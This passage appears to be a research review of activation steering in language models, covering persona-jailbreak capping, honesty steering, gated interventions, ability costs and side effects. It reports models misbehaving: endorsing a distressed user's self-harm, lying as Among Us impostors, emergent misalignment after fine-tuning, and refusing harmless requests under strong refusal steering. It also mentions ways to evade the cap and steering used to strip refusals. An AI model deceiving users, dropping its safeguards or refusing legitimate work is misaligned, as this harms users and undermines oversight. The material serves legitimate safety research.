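The safety test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful character and then asked a question to match. Lu and colleagues checked for lost ability with four benchmarks: 541 problems on following instructions, 1,400 on general knowledge, 1,000 on mathematics and 171 on emotional intelligence. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no measured loss of ability overall, and some settings slightly raised a few benchmark scores.

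The 60% is a relative reduction. Without any intervention, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would leave 26% to 35% of them working. Without the jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to the same questions at most 4.5% of the time, so capping removed more than half of the jailbreaks' effect but left much of it.

Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using the same 1,100 prompts and four benchmarks that produced the result. This makes the estimate optimistic, because the best of many settings usually scores highest partly by luck. The bias is probably small for the jailbreaks, since the standard error is only about 1.4 percentage points if 30% of 1,100 answers are harmful. The finding of no lost ability is more vulnerable to this bias. The search favoured settings where the benchmark changes summed to little or no loss, so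 a lucky gain on one benchmark could offset a real loss on another.

The choice of tests weakens the me­asurement more than luck does.

 

All 1,100 jailbreak prompts work by changing the model's character, which is what the axis measures, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of jailbreak. The benchmarks also don't test fiction or role-play. Requests for a particular literary voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant character, so a cap could plausibly make a model a duller writer without lowering any of the four benchmark scores.

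In the only later check, Lu and colleagues took four conversations that had gone wrong and replayed the user's messages with capping switched on. In one, a simulated user in distress had told Llama about wanting to leave the world behind, and Llama had endorsed the idea. The capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, Qwen had assured a user whose relatives were worried that the user was not losing touch with reality, and the capped version answered more cautiously. Four examples are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show capping working on gradual drift, which the jailbreak prompts don't test.

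### Restoring honesty

Herbster and colleagues tested whether steering can correct a model that is already behaving badly. They gave a model a malicious system prompt, such as an instruction to admit as little as possible, and tried to restore its honesty while the prompt stayed in place.

They recorded activations from answers written under honest and dishonest prompts and trained a probe to tell them apart. The probe supplies a direction v, of length 1, and a boundary m between the two groups. Writing ρ for a token's projection on v, the three methods they compared are:

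- Fixed shift: **h + αdv** at every token, where d is the gap between the average projections of the two groups.
- Target shift: **h + (s − ρ)v** if ρ is below m, and no change otherwise. The target s lies α standard deviations above the honest average.
- Mirror shift: **h + 2α(m − ρ)v** if ρ is below m, and no change otherwise. At α = 1, a token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it.

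The table applies them to three tokens, with a boundary of 6, a target of 10, a fixed shift of 8 and a mirror strength of 1.

| Projection before | Fixed shift | Target shift | Mirror shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5.5 | 13.5 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 18 | 10 | 10 |

All three shifts move the worst token by the same amount. The token at 5.5 is so close to the boundary that it may be harmless, and the mirror shift moves it by only 1, compared with 4.5 for the target shift and 8 for the fixed shift. The real honesty experiments used much higher strengths, 36 for the target shift and 4 for the mirror shift. A target 36 standard deviations above the honest average is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation is measured across whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens.

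A language model then scored the answers from 0 to 100 for honesty and, separately, for coherence. Herbster and colleagues ran the same test for compassion, with a system prompt that made the model dismissive towards people in distress. These are the scores for Llama 3.3 70B:

| | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system prompt | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious system prompt | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
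| Malicious + fixed shift | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious + target shift | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious + mirror shift | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Every method recovered most of the lost compassion and more than half of the lost honesty. The mirror shift was the gentlest and recovered the least. On a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, the fixed shift restored the most honesty, raising it from 31 to 80. The target shift raised it to 66 and the mirror shift to 54.

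Herbster and colleagues also chose the settings behind these scores based on the results. An earlier version of the paper tested Llama on 40 scenarios instead of 112 prompts and reported honesty scores of about 84 to 88, so the exact figures depend a good deal on the test.

Much of the effect came from changing how the model processed the malicious prompt. When Herbster and colleagues shifted only the answer tokens, honesty on Llama reached just 38 to 42.

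The same direction also worked in situations it was not built for. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target shift and 75.5% with the mirror shift. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* provides separate support for this result. It spreads the shift over many layers, and improved MASK honesty in six of seven models.

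Herbster and colleagues also had models play Among Us, a game in which impostors win by lying to their crewmates. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target shift and to 80% with the mirror shift. They attribute the increase to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces ability. But their tests on Llama show that steering towards honesty with the target shift does reduce ability. Some of the increase to 95% may therefore come from impostors playing worse, so the mirror shift's 80% is a more reliable measure of the effect of honesty.

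The hardest case was a model whose weights had been changed by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. After Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, 40.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, up from zero, and its MASK honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering it with the honesty direction from the original model raised MASK honesty to 79.4% with the target shift and 74.6% with the mirror shift, higher than before the fine-tuning. But the share of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively. Steering improved honesty, which it targeted, but left about half of the wider misalignment. A later section covers what remains in the weights.

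### Gates that vary by token

The target and mirror shifts use a hard boundary. A gate can instead output a number between 0 and 1 that scales the shift.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, built such a gate for steering several properties at once. Their method, MAT-STEER, learns one vector θ and one gate G for each property, and changes an activation a to

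**a + G₁(a)θ₁ + G₂(a)θ₂ + …**

Each gate is a small probe whose output passes through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe output of −4 gives a gate of about 0.02, which barely changes the token's activation, while an output of 2 gives a gate of about 0.88, which applies most of the shift. The method then rescales the activation to its original length.

Nguyen and colleagues train the vectors and gates together. The main objective makes shifted activations from bad answers resemble those from good ones. A penalty on the square of the gate keeps it near zero for good answers, and another penalty keeps most gates closed even for bad ones. A third penalty pushes the vectors towards right angles to each other, so that a shift against bias, for example, interferes less with one for truthfulness.

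On Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-STEER raised the multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA from 49.9% to 61.9%, compared with 52.7% for ITI. It also raised the score on a toxicity test from 48.1% to 57.6% (52.6% for ITI) and on a bias test from 51.8% to 60.3% (53.5% for ITI). When Nguyen and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, performance fell most without the penalty that keeps gates closed, which supports the case for acting on few tokens.

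Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues separate the gate from the shift altogether, so that a developer can add a gate to an existing method. If T(h) is the activation after the ordinary intervention and g is the gate's value for that token, the new activation is

**(1 − g)h + gT(h)**

The gate is trained on 32 examples of the unwanted behaviour and 32 neutral texts, the control set. Nobody has labelled which words make a sentence toxic, so the gate is trained on the average activation of each sentence and then applied to single tokens.

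For a fair comparison, each method could raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 5%, and lower the score on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, by at most 3%. The table gives the toxicity of the model's output, in percent, at each method's best setting within those limits.

| | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
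| Steering vector | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Steering vector + gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI + gate | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

The last three rows show competing methods that also adapt to the input. CAST turns steering on or off, MERA scales the shift by the distance from a probe's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation meant to leave harmless inputs alone.

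Adding a gate reduced toxicity in every pairing. The gate lets a developer strengthen the intervention without degrading the model's output on harmless text. The gate's advantage over rival methods is less consistent. On the largest model, CAST outperformed gated ITI without lowering the MMLU score. The models tested are also small, and toxicity is an easier target than dishonesty because it often shows in the wording.

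### How a gate fails

A gate can miss a case that needed correction, or it can fire on one that did not.

If the intervention fails to trigger on a harmful answer, the model behaves as it would have without it. This can happen with the Assistant Axis because it measures how assistant-like the model is, and a harmful answer can be assistant-like too. In one example from Lu and colleagues, Qwen played a human trafficker and described the character's methods. Steering it towards the assistant removed the character, but the new answer was phrased as recruitment advice and still mentioned identifying vulnerable people. Someone who knows the test could also look for prompts that keep the projection above the floor, where capping changes nothing.

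False alarms can do more damage overall than misses because harmless requests are so much more common. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a gate fires on 95% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, it would fire correctly 95 times and wrongly 1,998 times. More than nine in ten of its interventions would be mistakes, so the size of the shift on a harmless input matters as much as the gate's accuracy.

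Herbster and colleagues found that the target shift can act when it isn't needed. On Llama, ordinary exam questions produced activations below the honesty boundary, although they had nothing to do with lying. The target shift moved these activations all the way to its distant target, and the MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 65.8%. The mirror shift uses the same boundary but makes only small corrections near it, and the score fell only to 78.9%. For compassion, where the two groups of answers were easier to separate, the target shift lowered the score by about 4 points and the mirror shift barely changed it.

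The probe learned to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, and exam questions belong to neither group. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues address this by including a control set of neutral text in the gate's training data. The control set helps only to the extent that it resembles what users later send, and its 32 sentences can't cover much of that.

If a soft gate's probe can't tell the two groups apart, its output stays around 0.5, and every token gets about half of the full shift. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues regard this as a safe fallback, since the method then acts like ordinary steering. But for an operator who wanted harmless requests left alone, it is a failure, and it is hard to notice because the system seems to be working normally. The researchers suggest switching off the intervention at layers where the probe's accuracy is low.

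Whether steering can itself make a model easier to jailbreak is a separate risk, which a later section covers.

### Use in deployed models

Gated interventions probably don't add enough running time to keep them out of products. Herbster and colleagues measured about 61 milliseconds per token on Llama 3.3 70B with and without steering, and the differences between methods were within measurement noise. However, they tested one conversation at a time, and a commercial service handles many at once. A developer also has to search for a suitable layer in each new model. The best layers for honesty were about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen.

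In January 2026, Lu and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, described putting such interventions into production as an open challenge and noted that they had not tested any frontier models. This is the clearest statement on deployment, but it covers only their own method at that date. A company could use such an intervention without announcing it, so a lack of public documentation doesn't show whether any are in use.

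## What does an intervention cost in fluency and general ability?

Interventions often make a model write worse and answer fewer questions correctly, and the damage usually grows with the intervention's strength. ITI, for example, made LLaMA-7B worse at predicting ordinary web text. The loss can be too small to detect, as it was for capping, or large enough to reduce a model's exam score to nearly what guessing would get. In SteerScope, the broadest comparison so far, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) found no activation method that beat prompting at producing the wanted behaviour without also causing more side effects.

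### Why a shift damages a model

During training, each layer learns to process the activations that earlier layers produce from real text, which cover only a small part of the space of possible vectors. *Why Steering Works* (2026) makes the simplifying assumption that these activations lie on or near a thin surface, and assumes that later layers process an activation less reliably the further steering pushes it from that surface. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) notes that steering often requires a large shift, with a vector about as long as the activation itself or longer.

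The damage can also build up over a long answer, because each new token depends on the shifted activations before it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes activations drifting from their normal size or direction. The text then becomes repetitive and its perplexity rises.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, traced one kind of damage to a specific cause. An attention head decides which tokens to draw on by comparing a query, a vector computed from the current token, with a key computed from each available token. The higher the dot product, the more attention that token gets. If an intervention adds λr to the query q, the score of a token with key k changes (leaving out a constant scaling factor) to

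(q + λr)·k = q·k + λ(r·k)

The shift therefore favours tokens whose keys point along r, whether or not they are relevant to the question. Suppose two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, which gives them 88% and 12% of the attention. If r·k is 0 for the first token and 1 for the second, a strength of 2 raises the second score to 4, and the head splits its attention evenly.

Luo and colleagues found that in texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention away from these tokens, and more so at higher strengths. They studied only interventions on queries. A shift to the residual stream changes queries, keys and MLP outputs at once, so its damage is harder to trace.

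### How damage grows with strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives predictions from a simplified language model and tests them on eleven real ones. As the steering strength α rises, the probability that the target concept appears in the output follows an S-shaped curve. It changes slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off.

The cost follows a different curve. For small strengths, the increase in cross-entropy is approximately

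**increase ≈ c × α²**, where c is never negative

Doubling a small strength α therefore makes the damage about four times as large. The formula has no linear term in α because the theory assumes that training has already minimized the model's error, and near a minimum a small step in either direction raises the error only slightly. The real models showed the same U-shaped curve around α = 0 on a million tokens of web text.

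At very large strengths the damage to fluency and general ability levels off too, because the output stops depending on the prompt. The model normalises its final activation before choosing a token, so if αv is far larger than everything else in the sum, only the direction v remains. At a strength of 200, the most likely next words under steering towards joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Taimeskhanov and colleagues advise developers to find the strength at which the output breaks down, then search below it for the strongest effect that keeps the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit. They also cite a 2024 study by Stickland and colleagues, in which strong steering sometimes reduced a model's performance about as much as halving the computing power used to train it.

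The α² rule describes the average over ordinary text, so a weak intervention can still improve a particular task. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), a small Llama model did better on mathematical word problems and commonsense questions over a broad range of strengths, and began to lose accuracy only at the highest strength tested. Yang and colleagues also found that some weak interventions raised MMLU scores. When they reversed the direction, the gains disappeared or became losses, so the benefit came from the particular concept rather than from weak steering in general.

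The point at which a model breaks down also varies, so a setting that is safe for one behaviour may ruin the text for another. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) counted 942 severe losses of fluency across 24 test configurations. Of these, 915 came from one configuration, which steered a Llama model on the desire to create allies. In that configuration, the count rose from 30 with three layers steered to 624 with five.

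### SteerScope

SteerScope compares 23 methods on two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Nineteen change activations. The other four are two ways of prompting, full fine-tuning, and LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small added module. For each of up to 500 concepts, the methods learn from 72 pairs of answers to the same instruction, one that includes the concept and one that avoids it. The most elaborate prompting method instead has another language model write a prompt for the concept.

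One of the 15 metrics measures efficacy. GPT-4o-mini reads the steered model's answer to an ordinary instruction and gives it 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly the concept appears. Eleven more measure side effects:

- fluency and relevance to the instruction, which GPT-4o-mini also scores from 0 to 2
- knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, and the ability to follow precise instructions
- accuracy on TruthfulQA
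- two measures of social bias
- how often jailbreaks succeed, and how often the model refuses harmless requests

The remaining three measure how well an intervention carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much its effect depends on the choice of training examples.

Yang and colleagues combine the eleven side effects into one number. They divide each loss by the range of its scale, then average:

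**composite side effect = (1/11) × Σ (loss on a metric / range of that metric)**

If fluency falls from 2.0 to 1.8, for example, the normalised loss is 0.1. A composite of 0.10 means the eleven metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges. The composite can be low despite a serious loss on one metric, and an improvement on another metric lowers it further.

A-PSR was the most effective activation method overall. It acts at every layer, uses a gate to vary its strength from token to token, and is trained with the help of the same written prompts that the prompting method uses. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Simpler methods that use a difference between averages or a feature from a sparse autoencoder generally gave a worse trade-off than methods trained to produce the wanted output.

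A-PSR produced the target concept more strongly than the written prompts did, but no activation method, at any strength tested, exceeded the prompts' efficacy with side effects as low. An operator who needs a very strong effect may still prefer steering.

This result does not depend much on weighting all eleven metrics equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of draws for each model, no other method beat prompting on both counts at once. When they favoured sets that put nearly all the weight on a few metrics, the share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger.

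### Relevance and fluency in other languages

The table shows how selected methods changed the larger model's answers, first in English and then averaged across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Figures are differences from the unmodified model in the same language, in points on the 0-to-2 scales. The intervention strength was the same in every language.

| Gemma 2 9B | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss |
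|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 → 1.08 | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.04 → 0.03 |
| Fixed prompt | 1.45 → 1.46 | 0.51 → 0.70 | −0.03 → −0.12 |
| LoRA | 0.82 → 0.99 | 0.19 → 0.51 | 0.11 → 0.15 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.86 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.52 | 0.21 → 0.18 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 → 1.42 | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.10 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 → 1.32 | 0.44 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.20 |
| Difference between averages | 0.46 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.67 | 0.14 → 0.20 |
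| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.20 → 0.27 | 0.30 → 0.44 | 0.23 → 0.27 |

HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept. The fixed prompt tells the model to bring in the concept even if the answer makes no sense, which probably explains why the answers became so much less relevant. It also had a slightly larger effect than A-PSR on these 50 text concepts.

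LoRA fine-tuning had a smaller effect and larger losses than the written prompt in English. Full fine-tuning did even worse on relevance, but Yang and colleagues could test it on only 15 of the text concepts, so its results are less reliable.

Most methods still produced the concept in other languages, but the answers strayed further from the question. HyperSteer's loss of relevance nearly doubled. On the smaller model, steering with the difference between averages reduced fluency by 0.26 points in English and 0.58 in other languages. An operator who checked only for the intended behaviour would miss these losses.

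Steering methods also differ in how much data they need. HyperSteer and the difference between averages kept a relatively large share of their effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR and LoRA needed more examples to approach their best results.

SteerScope's main limitation is that it mostly measures whether a method can work a topic into an answer, which prompts do well. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven types of question, and steering did better than a prompt on five of them. SteerScope also doesn't cover the case Herbster and colleagues tested, where a malicious system prompt already instructs the model to be dishonest. And it applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20, which may not be the best layer for each of them.

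The automatic scores are imprecise too. In an earlier validation of the same scoring prompts, GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated at 0.58 with human ratings, about as closely as two people's ratings correlated with each other.

### When a safety gain lowers ability

Losses also appear when the target is a safety behaviour. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer and identified features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They then fixed one of these features at a high value, whatever the input, and compared the results with those of a system prompt about safety.

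| Phi-3 Mini | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
| Feature fixed at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature fixed at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

The refusal figures come from WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to mislead the model. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The stronger setting also cut the success rate of jailbreaks spread over several messages from 55.9% to 32.6%, but the system prompt did slightly better, at 29.4%, with almost no loss of ability.

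At the stronger setting, the model refused most of the harmless requests in WildGuard and scored only 11 points above guessing on MMLU, whose questions have four options. Refusals don't explain the low score, because O'Brien and colleagues found none in the benchmark answers. The model gave wrong answers more often, even in mathematics, and on MMLU it chose option C far more than any other.

Amplifying a feature connected with philosophy could lower the scores even more. In one answer, the model credited the computer scientist Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The losses therefore seem to come from this way of steering, not from a conflict between safety and ability. The pattern was similar in a shorter test on Llama 3.1 8B, where refusals of harmful requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0% and MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%.

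*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool from Goodfire that selects features from a plain description of the wanted behaviour. The researchers asked two Llama models 171 MMLU questions, had them reason in writing before answering, and repeated this for 14 behaviours, such as being funny, empathetic or misleading.

| | Behaviour (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Accuracy |
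|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer produced the behaviours somewhat more strongly, but accuracy fell by 20 points on the smaller model and 13 on the larger. Accuracy fell most for behaviours that the models did not already show on exam questions. Steering the smaller model to be "educational" cut its accuracy to 24.7%, no better than guessing. Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that were counted as wrong because they lacked the required answer tag.

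Sprejer and colleagues tested the tool only at its default strength. A lower strength might have preserved more accuracy, so their figures describe the tool without tuning and may understate how well it can perform.

### Reaching the same target with less damage

If some shifts are more harmful than others, a developer can look for the gentlest one that still has the wanted effect. This is the idea behind COAST, which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, proposed in May 2026. (They are a different group from the developers of MAT-STEER.)

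COAST keeps an activation's length fixed and changes only its direction. The possible results then lie on a sphere, which in three dimensions is like a globe with the steering direction d at the north pole. The developer chooses how closely the new activation must align with d, which fixes a latitude. Every point on that latitude is equally aligned with d, so COAST can use the one that disturbs other properties least.

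The shortest way to reach the latitude is to travel straight north, a method known as Slerp. This is the best choice if movement in every direction is equally harmful. COAST assumes that it is not, and looks for the point x on the latitude with the lowest damage:

**damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)**

Here h is the original activation, and Σ is a matrix that COAST estimates from activations on ordinary text. Σ makes the penalty for changing h larger along directions where activations are usually large.

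For example, let h = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and let d be the third axis. Suppose movement along the first axis does ten times as much damage as equal movement along either of the other two, and the target alignment is 0.6. Slerp moves h to (0.64, 0.48, 0.60), with a damage of 10 × 0.16² + 0.12² + 0.60² ≈ 0.63. The least damaging point on the same latitude is about (0.73, 0.32, 0.60), with a damage of 0.48. Reaching it takes less movement along the first axis and more along the second.

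Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, measuring success by how often steering changed whether a model complied with a request. When COAST and activation addition succeeded equally often, accuracy on six short benchmarks was up to 20% higher with COAST. COAST slowed the models by only 0.9% to 4%.

But Slerp did almost as well as COAST. Averaged over all strengths, the two methods' accuracy differed by at most about 0.3 percentage points, and Slerp was slightly ahead on two of the four models. COAST's largest advantage in steering success was 2 points. Most of the improvement over activation addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed and aiming for a set alignment, which Slerp also does, rather than from the choice of point on the latitude.

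The damage formula also had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with benchmark accuracy on one model. But both change as the intervention gets stronger, so a simpler measure, such as the distance moved, might have predicted accuracy just as well.

COAST avoids directions where activations are normally large, because the model seems to use them heavily. But *Why Steering Works* attributes damage to activations leaving the region they normally occupy. If that is correct, moving them along little-used directions could do more damage. The small difference between COAST and Slerp does not settle which view is right.

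Two other repairs address the causes described earlier. Luo and colleagues first tried removing every part of a shift that redirects attention, but this also removed most of the intended effect, so redirecting attention is evidently part of how the steering works. Their method, SKOP, removes only the parts that draw attention away from the tokens an attention head relies on. It reduced the loss of ability by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95% of the steering effect. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* trains a second model on normal activations and uses it to move shifted activations back towards the usual region. On a Llama model, this improved the trade-off between expressing the intended concept and staying fluent.

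### What multiple-choice tests miss

Many ability scores in this section come from multiple-choice tests. SteerScope's MMLU test, like the one used for ITI, only compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so it can't detect text that becomes repetitive or drifts off topic. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites an earlier study by Panickssery and colleagues in which moderate steering lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points, while stronger steering visibly worsened open-ended writing.

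A small increase in the error rate also does more harm on longer tasks. Suppose an intervention raises the chance of a mistake at each step from 1% to 2%, and one mistake spoils the result. The success rate falls from 99% to 98% on a one-step question, but from about 61% to 36% on a 50-step task. The drop would be smaller for a model that notices and corrects its own mistakes, but only if the intervention leaves that ability intact.

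SteerScope covers little of this. GPT-4o-mini scored the fluency and relevance of answers of at most 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, and the mathematics problems came from the easiest level of their benchmark. Sprejer and colleagues' test is closer to multi-step work because the models had to reason in writing. The models' least coherent answers were right 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the most coherent.

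Even that test used ordinary chat models, as did SteerScope, the Phi-3 study and COAST. Models trained to reason at length may write thousands of tokens before they answer, and an intervention that stays on acts on every one. The extra reasoning could help a model recover from the disturbance, or it could give the disturbance more time to build up. These four studies don't show which happens.

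## Which other behaviours change when one is steered?

An intervention can leave a model's exam scores unchanged and still change how it treats users, how it judges right and wrong, or which political statements it agrees with. Researchers who measured such changes have often found them in behaviours with no obvious connection to the one being steered.

### Anthropic's study of 29 features

An early systematic test was Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which used Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now several generations old. The researchers chose 29 of the millions of features that Anthropic had already found in this model with a sparse autoencoder, most of them related to social bias, political views or neutrality. They added each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29, accuracy on two knowledge tests held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond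 that, so the researchers looked for side effects within this range.

Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10% on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine kinds of stereotype, such as those about age, religion and disability. The same change also increased the age-bias score by 13%, although nothing about the feature suggested a link to age.

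Amplifying the feature increased gender bias, although the label might also lead someone to expect less of it. In an example from *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the model had to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question. Without steering, it offered some versions with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5 it wrote only "she" and explained that most nurses have historically been women. At strength 12 it ignored the sentence and discussed women in elementary teaching. Anthropic had labelled each feature by the texts in which it is active, and those texts don't reliably show what the model will do when someone amplifies the feature.

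Steering one political opinion also changed others. Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, as expected, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. A feature about immigrants taking jobs raised the anti-immigration share by only 3.9 points, while a "political neutrality" feature raised it by 24 points.

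Some of these links probably come from the model's training text, where opinions on different issues tend to go together. Durmus and colleagues saw similar effects when they used prompts instead of steering. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51.5% of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion. The pattern was not simple, though, because a prompt to strongly support abortion rights gave 40.9%.

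Some side effects were beneficial. Amplifying either a neutrality feature or a feature for considering multiple perspectives tended to lower all nine kinds of bias. At strength 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. Amplifying the neutrality feature also made the model slightly less accurate on the bias questions.

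### Side effects on safety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of five steering methods on three small models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). Three methods use the difference between average activations as a direction. DIM removes this direction from the activations, ACE resets it to a baseline level, and CAA adds it at the tokens after the user's instruction. PCA and LAT instead add a direction along which the recorded activations, or the differences between them, vary most.

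The researchers steered the models to reduce bias and hallucination (claims that are unsupported or contradict a given text), and to stop refusing harmful requests. Removing refusal is an attack rather than a safety measure, but they included it because people often use steering this way and it shows what else changes in a jailbroken model.

They summarise the side effects in one number:

**entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)**, taken over the tests outside the target

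If one test score changes by 1 point and another by 7, the entanglement is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5 points. Squaring gives large changes more weight and stops gains and losses from cancelling out. The table gives the entanglement in percentage points, combined across all methods and models.

| Behaviour measured | Refusal removed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
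| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The social behaviours are agreeing uncritically with the user, favouring one company's products, claiming human traits, and trying to keep the user talking. Epistemic integrity combines TruthfulQA with a test of whether the model distorts an opinion it was asked to rephrase.

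Social behaviours changed most overall, and the worst single result was a drop of 76%. But the largest average change came from removing refusal, which someone trying to make a model safer would not do. When the target was hallucination, moral judgement changed more than social behaviour.

Some of the smaller figures may be partly noise. Each social behaviour had only about 110 test prompts, compared with roughly 450 to 500 for each reasoning test. If steering flipped 10% of the answers, each equally likely to get better or worse, the score would typically move by about 3 points with 110 prompts and 1.4 with 500. Because the entanglement measure squares these changes, movement in either direction increases it. This could account for much of the 3.7 in the table, but not the 12.9. The scores for social behaviour also come from GPT-4o, which agrees well but imperfectly with human raters on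 these tests, and Siu and colleagues advise reading them as trends.

Reasoning hardly changed, in contrast to the large losses of ability in the previous section. One likely reason is that the researchers discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a KL divergence of 0.1. The main reasoning tests also required only a single-letter answer. When the researchers dropped the KL limit, entanglement often more than doubled for the refusal and hallucination targets.

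A gate that checked the prompt before steering brought entanglement back down for these two targets, with similar or better efficacy. It worked less well for bias, because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it, and it often allowed steering when it should have blocked it. Even with the gate, steering against hallucination had serious side effects, leaving Llama far more biased on one test and worse at moral judgement.

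Overall, the side effects did more harm than good. Of 990 changes in scores outside the target, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were also larger on average, and accounted for 84.3% of the sum of squared changes. This is plausibly because training has already brought good conduct close to its limit, so it has more room to fall than to rise. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested 53 traits in two open models, and its results fit this explanation. Steering strongly increased exaggeration and impoliteness in one of the models, but steering towards respectfulness or dependability made no improvement. The one clear exception in Siu and colleagues' results was that removing refusal improved epistemic integrity more than it harmed it.

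#### The same target, opposite politics

Siu and colleagues also asked the models to choose between left-leaning and right-leaning statements. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma to the left and Llama to the right, so testing the intervention only on Gemma would have suggested the wrong direction for Llama. Across the experiments, the largest shifts were 25% to the right and 28% to the left. (The abstract on *SteeringSafety*'s conference page gives 21% and 19%.)

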